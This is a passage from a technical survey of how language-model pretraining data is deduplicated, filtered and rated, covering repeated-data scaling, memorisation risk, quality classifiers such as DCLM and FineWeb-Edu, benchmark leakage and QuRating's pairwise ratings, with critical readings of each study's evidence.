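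The size of this effect is less certain than its shape. The curve has three constants fitted to only six points, and a 1% error in the gap between a run's loss and the 2.365 floor changes the compute figure by about 3%. Each setting had one training run, and all the repeats were exact copies of whole documents. The weight decay was 0.01, a tenth of the value that Lovelace and colleagues treat as standard, so the models may have been unusually prone to overfitting. The peaks are also broad, and the paper gives the largest model's worst case as near 100 copies in one place and 155 in another.

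Across model sizes, the most damaging number of copies followed

copies = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

For 800 million parameters this gives about 66 copies, reasonably close to the 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found. It can't hold for very large models, because above roughly 60 billion parameters it gives less than one copy. The paper's abstract states that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but in the paper's own fit the amount grows as C^0.93, slightly slower than compute.

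For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives about 50 copies. A page that stayed online for years could easily have that many in FineWeb, and Penedo and colleagues' samples were too small to reveal this kind of damage. Whether the damage occurs in practice depends on how much of the corpus such pages make up and how many copies a training run uses.

### Documents with the same meaning

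Texts with different wording can also act as repeats, especially in stronger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* supports this with evidence from gradients. A document's gradient has one number per parameter, showing how the loss on that document would change if the parameter changed. Two documents with similar gradients push the model in similar directions, so the model learns less from the second.

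The team translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German, and compared the gradients of each text with those of its translations. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts. The gradients mostly reflected the language and other surface features. In stronger models, the gradients of a text and its translation were clearly more similar than those of unrelated texts. This similarity also increased during training.

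Larger corpora also contain more close matches than one would predict from small samples. The team computed embeddings for about 190 million educational web pages and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour, using samples of different sizes. As the samples grew to about a million pages, this distance shrank along a predictable curve. Beyond ten million, it shrank much faster. In a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the distance departed from the curve at about a tenth of that size, which suggests that text written by language models is less varied.

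A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a corpus contains K equally common meanings, and training draws n documents from it at random. Let σ² be the variance of a single document's gradient. Gradients of documents with the same meaning have a correlation of ρ, and all other pairs have a correlation of zero. Two random documents share a meaning with probability 1/K, so the average of n gradients has a variance of

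(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1) × ρσ²/K] = (σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K]

The first term in the brackets comes from the n documents and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. With m unrelated documents, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

The table uses K = 100 million and two invented values of ρ, 0.1 for a weak model and 0.8 for a strong one.

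| Documents drawn | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 91 million | 56 million |
| 1 billion | 500 million | 111 million |
| 10 billion | 909 million | 123 million |
| no limit | 1 billion | 125 million |

The strong model gains almost nothing beyond a billion documents, while the weak model still benefits. An experiment on a small proxy model could therefore make a repetitive corpus look better than it would be for a large model.

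The paper's training experiment doesn't directly test how much paraphrases or translations in a corpus raise a large model's loss. Models that recognise translations were too expensive for the team to train, so it used exact copies as a stand-in, drawing documents with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The penalty for repetition was small for the smallest models and grew quickly with model size. But the largest model also trained on ten times as many tokens as the smallest, and so trained on each document about ten times as often, which alone could explain much of the trend. The gradient measurements are good evidence that strong models treat translations as related, but they don't measure the effect on loss.

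### Memorisation and privacy

A model that has memorised its training text may reproduce it, including names, addresses or copyrighted passages. The risk rises steeply with the number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues measured it as about a thousand times higher for text that appears ten times than for text that appears once.

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted models with the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the continuation matched the original word for word. The share of passages that models completed correctly rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, and also rose with model size and prompt length. This increase with the number of copies is slower than the one Kandpal and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different risks. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often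 a passage appears unprompted, while Carlini and colleagues tested what someone who already has part of a passage can extract.

Chudnovsky and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which even one copy of a benchmark's test set in the training data could push a model's measured loss below the lowest loss possible for a model that had never seen the test set.

Deduplication removes the copies that raise the risk most but doesn't protect text that appears only once, as Lee and colleagues' experiments on C4 showed. It also leaves two other gaps:

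- It doesn't catch a short secret that appears in many different documents. If 50 unrelated pages contain the same phone number, MinHash keeps them all, and the number is far too short for a 50-token passage filter.
- It doesn't limit epochs. After four passes over a deduplicated corpus, the model has seen every document four times, and documents from a source with a higher weight more often still.

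Protecting personal data therefore requires finding and removing it directly, however few copies there are.

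## Filtering with a trained quality classifier

After deduplication, most pipelines score the remaining pages with a trained classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones. CCNet's perplexity score requires only examples of good text, whereas a classifier also requires ordinary web pages for comparison, or pages that someone has graded. The classifier's usefulness depends heavily on which pages and grades its builders choose.

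### Separating reference text from crawl text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI filtered the Common Crawl text for GPT-3:

1. Collect reference text as positive examples. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to.
2. Take unfiltered crawl pages as negative examples.
3. Train a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a document comes from the reference text.
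4. Score each crawl page, and keep it if a random number exceeds 1 minus its score.

The random number comes from a Pareto distribution. With OpenAI's setting, α = 9, a page with score s is kept with probability (2 − s)^(−9). That is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some that didn't resemble the reference text. *The Pile* (2021) describes the same rule with α = 3, which kept 24% of pages, where α = 9 would have kept 6%.

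Many later pipelines use a fixed cut-off instead, and fastText as the classifier. FastText learns a vector for each word, and optionally for each pair of neighbouring words. It averages these vectors over the page and applies a logistic regression to the result. In effect, every word or pair carries a number, and the score depends on their average, z (plus a constant, left out here):

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

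A page full of phrases like "this happens because" might have z = 2 and score 0.88, while one full of "add to basket" might have z = −2 and score 0.12. The classifier cannot check whether an explanation is correct.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a fastText classifier to select web pages for the DCLM-Baseline dataset. Their 200,000 positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, largely written by language models, and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They paired each ELI5 question with its top-scoring answer. The 200,000 negative examples were random web pages that had already passed hand-written rules. They kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

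### DCLM's comparisons of methods and reference text

DCLM is a testbed for comparing datasets with fixed training recipes. Its main score, CORE, averages accuracy over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect model 100. Li and colleagues compared scoring methods by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens each:

| Selection method | CORE |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
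| Top 20% by PageRank (how central a site is in the web's links) | 26.1 |
| SemDeDup | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on neural embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is suitable | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Average of the top few prediction scores per word | 29.2 |
| fastText with OpenHermes and ELI5 | 30.2 |

FastText did best, although it is much simpler than most of the alternatives. Keeping low-perplexity text also helped in DCLM's experiments, unlike in those of Ankner and colleagues. DCLM's reference model was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, so the perplexity result is some of the best evidence that CCNet's approach works for modern language models.

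The choice of reference text mattered even more. The models in this comparison had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, and each classifier kept the 10% of the data it scored highest. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, so guessing scores 25%.

| Reference text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
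| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Filtering with the three conventional reference sets gave lower CORE scores than using no classifier. The row without a classifier comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, with the same training settings. With a higher learning rate, the OpenHermes and ELI5 filter helped more, raising CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3. Li and colleagues could not study variation between runs in depth, so small differences in these tables may be noise. But the gap between the best and worst reference sets is over six points.

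One reason for poor results is that a classifier discards good text that is unlike its reference set. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) applied GPT-3's rule at six strengths, with OpenWebText2 as the reference, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of each result. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose, then fell. Gao also measured how much of each filtered set resembled books. That share stayed about level until the filter was discarding around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts started to disappear even earlier.

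### Learning a large model's grades

A classifier can also learn from grades, which lets its builders describe what they want instead of finding examples of it. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. They asked Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, to grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the prompt, which adds one point at each of these levels:

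- some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements
- material relevant to education, but superficial or disorganised
- coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula
- text like a textbook chapter or tutorial, with little irrelevant material
- outstanding material for teaching in primary or grade school

The prompt asks for school-level material because the team didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

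Grading all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb this way would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly 600 times as much as one of the team's own training runs, so the team trained a small model to imitate Llama's grades. An existing embedding model with about 110 million parameters turns each page into an embedding, and a linear regression predicts the grade from it. The filter keeps pages whose predicted grade rounds to 3 or more, so a prediction of 2.6 is enough. On 50,000 pages held back for testing, the small model's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82% (F1 combines the share of pages the small model kept that Llama also kept with the share of pages Llama kept that the small model found). Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9%.

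Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The gain was larger on ARC, which is closer to the material the prompt was written to select. Training on FineWeb-Edu also lowered perplexity on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but raised it on general web pages and social media.

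### Combining classifiers to keep more text

Two good classifiers can choose very different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% got that rating from both.

Working at NVIDIA, Su and colleagues combined three classifiers to find more usable text. One was DCLM's fastText model, and the other two had learned educational grades from different large language models. The method has three steps:

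1. Rank all pages with each classifier and divide each ranking into 20 equal buckets, numbered 0 to 19.
2. Give each page the highest of its three bucket numbers. A page in buckets 4, 11 and 19 gets 19.
3. Test the buckets. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% trained and continued training it on 50 billion tokens, with 34% from the bucket under test. It then grouped the buckets into five quality levels by benchmark results.

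If the three classifiers always agreed, bucket 19 would hold 5% of pages. If they were independent, it would hold 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. It actually held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers mostly selected different text.

To compare the classifiers, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models for a trillion tokens, using pages that each method rated highly in the same 13 snapshots:

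| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high | MMLU | Average of nine other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Three combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The combination selected two to three times as much text without losing accuracy. Its small lead in accuracy is less convincing. The DCLM run scored 33.9 on Social IQA, close to chance for a test with three options, while the other two runs scored about 46. Without that task, the DCLM classifier has the best average. The combined set is also larger, so training probably repeated it fewer times.

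Models trained on the published DCLM-Baseline dataset score far higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, but the same table shows that the two datasets' classifiers perform about equally well on the same pages. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from other steps or from repetition.

The finished datasets show the trade between accuracy and quantity. Each of these 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset under test:

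| Dataset | Unique real tokens | Synthetic tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | none | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | none | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 0.6 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The full Nemotron-CC dataset matches DCLM-Baseline on MMLU and has over four times as much unique text. Its high-quality part scores six points higher but leaves out most of that text. Nearly half of the high-quality part consists of questions and answers that a language model wrote from the pages, so filtering alone doesn't explain the higher score. Su and colleagues also stopped applying hand-written rules to pages that a classifier rated highly, because the rules were removing 18% of the best tokens.

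The amount of data a filter keeps matters more in longer training runs. The team trained another 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. Drawing that many tokens from the high-quality part alone would have taken more than six passes over it. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two models differ in their whole training recipes, not only in how their data was filtered.

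### Choosing reference text by testing it

DCLM's results show that good reference text is hard to pick by intuition. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a way to test candidates before training a classifier on them. For each test, the MiniCPM team took a one-billion-parameter model already trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, with 30% from the candidate text and 70% from the usual mix. Candidates that improved benchmark results became reference text. Each test took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens.

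The texts that passed included OpenHermes, ELI5, textbooks and pages that a language model had graded highly. The team took negative examples from several web corpora, trained a fastText classifier, and retrained it on pages that the previous version had labelled. They chose fastText partly for its speed, and estimate that it can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs, with no GPUs.

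*Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) used this classifier to filter FineWeb, producing a dataset of about a trillion English tokens. In tests with 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on about 100 billion tokens, average accuracy on nine English tasks was 42.3% for FineWeb, 44.6% for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9% for the new dataset. About 40% of the new dataset's lead over FineWeb-Edu came from one task, CommonsenseQA, on which FineWeb-Edu did worse than unfiltered FineWeb. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of testing the reference text from the effects of the varied negative examples or the retraining.

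### Why the filter works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2026) presents evidence against two common assumptions about classifier filtering. The first is that the classifier finds web pages resembling the reference text, and the second is that training on the reference text itself would be even better if there were enough of it.

A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and crawl documents gives document x the score

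s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_ref and p_crawl are the document's probabilities under the reference text and the crawl. This puts documents in order of the ratio p_ref / p_crawl, which is not the same as ordering them by p_ref. An invented example with two kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of reference text | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 4% | 8% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
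| Worked answer to a physics question | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.91 |

News stories are four times as common as physics answers in the reference text, but they rank lower because they are even more common in the crawl. A filter that requires a ratio of at least 2 removes them all. Among the pages that remain, the proportions are those of the crawl:

p_kept(x) = p_crawl(x) / Z if the ratio is high enough, and 0 otherwise

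where Z is the share of the crawl that the filter keeps. The result can therefore differ a lot from the reference text, even with a perfect classifier.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens without repetition. They filtered a web corpus with several reference sets and at several strengths. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, but accuracy eventually dropped when the reference set was mathematical web pages. As filtering became stricter, loss on the reference text usually fell and then rose, and with two of the reference sets the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering. Loss and accuracy improved together only when the classifier used ARC-Easy itself as the reference.

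The team split one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the top-scoring part but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The top-scoring part was also closest to ARC-Easy in embedding space. Continuing to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that part improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while training on the whole reference set didn't. So the classifier in effect filters the reference set too, and the part it scores highest is more useful for the benchmark.

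This would also explain how filtered crawl text can beat reference text. The team used an instruction dataset, OpenOrca, to select the top 20% of the crawl, and used the result as a new reference set, large enough to train on. A second classifier, trained with this set as its reference, then selected the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the reference set. But because the reference set was itself loosely filtered crawl text, the experiment comes close to comparing a strict filter with a loose one. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large supply of text such as textbooks.

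Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the filter mainly removes noise, since reference documents that resemble the crawl are likely to be worse. That is plausible, but the news stories in the example rank low because they are common, and many may be well written. Closeness to the benchmark could explain the accuracy gains just as well. Methods that resample the crawl to match the reference distribution gave lower loss on OpenOrca but lower benchmark accuracy, which fits either explanation.

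Another of their experiments suggests that the score doesn't measure quality in general. If it did, they reason, training on high-scoring text should help even with predicting low-scoring text. This mostly held when they created poor text by scrambling the words in some documents, but not for classifier scores. Models trained on middle-scoring pages even predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%.

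What counts as quality also depends on what the model is for. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on grades for accuracy, clarity, coherence and grammar, without aiming for educational value. The French and English models they built with it had weak benchmark scores, but a language-model judge tended to prefer their writing to that of similar models. The team acknowledges that other training choices may have lowered the benchmark scores.

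### Sensitivity to style and format

A classifier can pick up any feature that separates its two sets of examples. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than typical web pages, favoured short pages. Removing short documents from the reference set wasn't enough, and the bias disappeared only when they also chose crawl examples of matching length. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) raises a similar concern about DCLM's recipe. DCLM's negative examples include many well-written news articles and its positive ones are mostly questions and answers, so the classifier may learn to treat the news format itself as a sign of poor quality.

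Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style alone affects educational grades. They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep all the facts and add none. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two graded classifiers from Nemotron-CC. The mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu and by slightly more with the other two. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the documents passed the threshold of 3 only after rewriting.

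One page was a customer's account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version had the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and referred to the customer as "a user". Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu rounds to 3. Rewriting hardly changed the score of a lesson on binary code, which was already 4.17.

The experiment shows that presentation can change a filter's decision, which anyone could exploit to get a page into training corpora. It doesn't show that the filter selects worse training data, because nobody trained a model on the newly admitted text. Some of the increase may be justified, since the grading prompt rewards coherent and well-organised writing. Rewritten pages can also be good training data. When Su and colleagues replaced low-quality pages with versions rewritten in Wikipedia style, average accuracy rose from 52.5%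 to 54.0%.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked master's students to grade 100 documents with the same prompt, with three students grading each document. Their grades averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so this gap can't be taken as the typical error across the web. The lower grades also don't necessarily mean the text is less useful, because Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited value for choosing training data.

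### Benchmark questions in filtered text

A filter that favours text resembling exam questions may also favour benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 benchmark items, each with its answer, into 99,965 FineWeb documents and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put all 25 items from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make those items 20 times as common, from 25 in 100,000 documents to 25 in 5,000.

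Leaked questions don't seem to explain DCLM's results, though. When Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions and answer options they could find in DCLM-Baseline and trained a new 6.9-billion-parameter model, it scored 52.7 on MMLU, compared with 51.8 before the removal. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model that used DCLM's data, and OLMo 2 did 6.2 points better on those questions than on the rest. But EuroLLM, a model from a different team, had a similar gap of 6.4 points, so those questions may be easier or more widely copied across the web.

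## Rating documents by pairwise comparison with QuRating

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a language model's grades of individual pages. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model compare texts in pairs, then trained a smaller model on those choices to score individual texts. They scored four qualities separately, which let them test which ones make text more useful for training.

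### Criteria and judgements

The judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. For each pair of texts, it had to choose the one that

- has the more polished and beautiful writing style
- contains more facts and trivia, with obscure facts counting for more than common knowledge
- has more educational value, such as clear explanations or step-by-step reasoning
- requires more expertise and prior knowledge to understand.

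Wettig and colleagues checked these prompts on 40 clearly strong and 40 clearly weak texts for each criterion. For educational value, the strong texts included Khan Academy lessons, and the weak ones included transcripts of reality television. The judge's choices matched theirs on 92% of pairs for facts and trivia and on over 97% for the other three criteria.

They then collected judgements on 250,000 pairs of snippets per criterion from SlimPajama. Each snippet had at most 512 tokens, because the judge tended to choose by position when the texts were long. Even with short texts, it favoured one position despite an instruction to ignore the order. To cancel this out, the team had the judge compare each pair 20 times in each order and averaged the results. For example, if the judge picks a guide to fixing a dripping tap over a plumber's advertisement 19 of 20 times when the guide comes first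 and 16 of 20 times when it comes second, its preference for the guide is 35/40, or 0.88. All the judgements together cost $2,820.

### Comparing or grading

The direct evidence for comparing texts comes from ten examples. They range from a passage by F. Scott Fitzgerald, through a restaurant review, to a string of random characters. Wettig and colleagues ranked them by writing style, then had GPT-3.5-turbo either grade each one from 1 to 10 or compare all 45 pairs. They measured agreement with their own ranking by Kendall's tau:

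tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for grades. Ignoring ties, comparisons put about 40 pairs in the right order and grades about 36. Comparisons were also more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across three runs, against 0.06 for grades. This evidence is thin because the difference is about four pairs on one criterion, judged by the researchers' own taste. They also cite research in psychology and education suggesting that human assessors are more consistent when they compare texts.

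In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) prefer direct grades. They reasonably argue that when two good texts hardly differ, it matters little which is better, because a curator would want to keep both. They also object that comparing N documents takes N × (N − 1) comparisons, but QuRating compares each document only once, using about 500,000 documents in 250,000 pairs. Grading 35,700 documents for DataMan cost $13,858, about five times as much as QuRating's judgements, probably because the team used GPT-4 and 14 criteria.

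### Turning preferences into ratings

QuRating converts preferences into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each text a rating s and assumes that

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_B − s_A)))

If the tap guide has a rating of 1.5 and the advertisement has a rating of −0.5, the gap is 2 and the guide should win with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and equal ratings give 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every rating would not change it.

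The rater is a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with four outputs, one per criterion. During training it rates the two texts in a pair separately, and the formula turns the gap into a predicted probability q. Training then reduces

loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

where p is the judge's preference. For the tap guide, p is 0.88. Equal ratings would give a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 2 gives 0.38. Once trained, the rater needs only one text at a time, so it can score a whole corpus without any further comparisons.

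Wettig and colleagues trained the rater only on pairs where the judge preferred one text at least 75% of the time. This excluded between a quarter and a third of the pairs, depending on the criterion. The rater agreed with the judge on 93% to 95% of held-out pairs, but these also excluded close calls. The team chose comparisons partly because they capture fine differences, yet the rater was never trained on the closest pairs. Clear winners were especially rare for code. Only 27% of GitHub pairs had one on writing style.

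The team used the rater to score 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens.

### Sampling with a temperature

The simplest way to use the ratings is top-k selection, which keeps the highest-rated documents until the token budget is full. QuRating instead draws documents at random, without replacement, with probabilities

p(d) ∝ exp(s / τ)

where τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the ratings count. With a gap of 2 between the tap guide and the advertisement, a draw at τ = 1 is e², or 7.4, times as likely to pick the guide. At τ = 2 it is e¹, or 2.7, times as likely. As τ approaches 0, the method becomes top-k selection. As τ grows without limit, every document becomes equally likely, which is uniform sampling.

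Before sampling, Wettig and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 2 in the sampling formula therefore means two standard deviations, which need not match a preference of 0.88. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, selecting 30 billion of 260 billion tokens would keep these shares of documents:

| Rating | Top-k | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
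| Two standard deviations above average | 100% | 45% | 26% | 12% |
| Average | 0% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 0% | 1% | 4% | 12% |

At τ = 2 the selection is mild, and most of the best-rated text is still left out.

The formula also has a link to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chat models. In RLHF, developers reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. If τ sets the strength of the penalty and the rating s is the reward, the ideal result gives a text y the probability

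p*(y) = p_corpus(y) × exp(s(y) / τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training on documents sampled in proportion to exp(s / τ) aims at the same distribution. Sampling with QuRating is therefore roughly equivalent to pretraining on the whole corpus and then using RLHF to make the model write highly rated documents. The equivalence is only approximate, partly because the sampler can pick each document only once.

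### Results with 1.3-billion-parameter models

For each selection method, Wettig and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. They kept the shares of web text, books, code and other domains fixed, so the results reflect which documents each method chose within a domain. The baselines included selection by perplexity and DSIR, which favours text whose word pairs resemble those of a target such as Wikipedia. Accuracy is averaged over ten tasks.

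| Selection method | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, top-k | 10.59 | 46.7 |
| Writing style, τ = 2 | 8.90 | 45.0 |
| Writing style, top-k | 10.53 | 43.4 |
| Lowest perplexity | 11.92 | 41.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 9.97 | 43.5 |
| DSIR, Wikipedia as target | 10.67 | 42.9 |
| DSIR, books as target | 11.00 | 43.8 |
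| Uniform, 50% more data | 8.46 | 46.8 |

Sampling by educational value at τ = 2 improved results on all ten tasks and nearly matched uniform sampling with 45 billion tokens. After tuning on 10,000 instructions, the educational-value model won 57.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 against the uniform-sampling model.

Top-k selection raised perplexity because the highest-rated documents cover only part of the held-out text. Perplexity rose most on Wikipedia, from 9.5 with uniform sampling to 18.7 with top-k selection by educational value and 32.2 by facts and trivia. SlimPajama's Wikipedia text is in many languages, and English text tends to be rated higher, so top-k selection probably removed most of the text in other languages. With τ = 2, perplexity on Wikipedia stayed below 10 for both criteria.

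Accuracy didn't suffer in the same way, because a narrow selection can help on some tasks. Top-k selection by educational value raised accuracy on ARC-Easy from 57.5% to 66.6% but lowered it on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 68.6% to 66.4%. Selecting text that requires little expertise slightly improved accuracy on all three common-sense tasks.

Selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity of the four criteria, but almost no gain in accuracy. Perplexity differed by only 0.03 between the best and worst criteria at τ = 2, and writing style's biggest improvement was on books. Predicting novels better may not help much with science questions. As a control, the team also trained a model on text sampled for poor writing style at τ = 2, and it scored 45.1, slightly above the model trained on good style. The same control for educational value scored 44.7, two points below the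 model trained on highly rated text.

### Ordering the same data by difficulty

A curriculum changes the order of the training data without changing its contents. Wettig and colleagues ordered the 30 billion uniformly sampled tokens by required expertise, with some randomness. Training from low to high expertise raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 45.5% and lowered perplexity from 8.96 to 8.92. The reverse order gave 45.4% accuracy and left perplexity unchanged.

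If starting with easy text helped, the reverse order should have done worse than a random one. The two opposite orders gave nearly the same gain, which suggests that something else caused it, possibly variation between runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for training models on easy text first.

### Cost and weaknesses

Rating the corpus took 520 hours on H100 GPUs, while training a model on 30 billion tokens took 200. With uniform sampling, a model would need 50% more data, or about 100 extra hours of training, to match the best model trained using the ratings. At this scale, the ratings would save more compute than they used only after six training runs. Rating is more worthwhile for larger models, but Wettig and colleagues tested only one model size and caution that the results may not transfer.

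The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, is also long outdated. The team used it because GPT-4 was too expensive for so many judgements. A stronger model might grade single texts as reliably as it compares them, which would remove much of the reason for using pairs. The team expects the difference between the two methods to vary with the model and the prompt.

Samples of text rated highly on the educational criterion included documents that were about schools and universities but taught nothing. An admissions page, for instance, might score well just for its subject. Wettig and colleagues suggest fixing this flaw with a better prompt or a stronger judge.

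The bias towards English persisted even though the judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore language. The team had collected judgements only on English Wikipedia pages, so the rater had little chance to learn what makes a Polish article good. *MuRating* (2025) extends pairwise rating to other languages through translation.

### Retests of the four ratings

Two later teams trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text selected with QuRating's ratings. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 30 billion tokens and kept domain shares fixed. *FIRE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 20 billion tokens and top-k selection. The three papers use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

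| Experiment | Random | Writing style | Expertise | Facts and trivia | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues, τ = 2 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| Wettig and colleagues, top-k | 44.9 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 43.8 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 46.1 | 46.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, top-k | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 |

Selecting documents by educational value improved on random selection by 2.4 points in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, but by only 0.1 in Xu and colleagues'. Zhuang and colleagues kept about 5% of their pool and Xu and colleagues about 3%, so the strictness of the filtering doesn't explain the difference on its own. Domain shares may matter more, because Xu and colleagues don't mention fixing them, but the experiments also differed in tasks and training length.

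The poor result for writing style also looks less reliable. Educational value beat writing style by 1.7 points in the original experiment at τ = 2, but by only 0.3 and 0.1 in the retests. The original result alone is not a good reason to discard the writing-style rating.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier, trained on direct grades, which scored 45.8, while QuRating's educational value rater scored 46.2. This is about as close as these papers come to comparing direct grading with pairwise comparison by training models, but the gap is small, and the two raters also had different judges and prompts.

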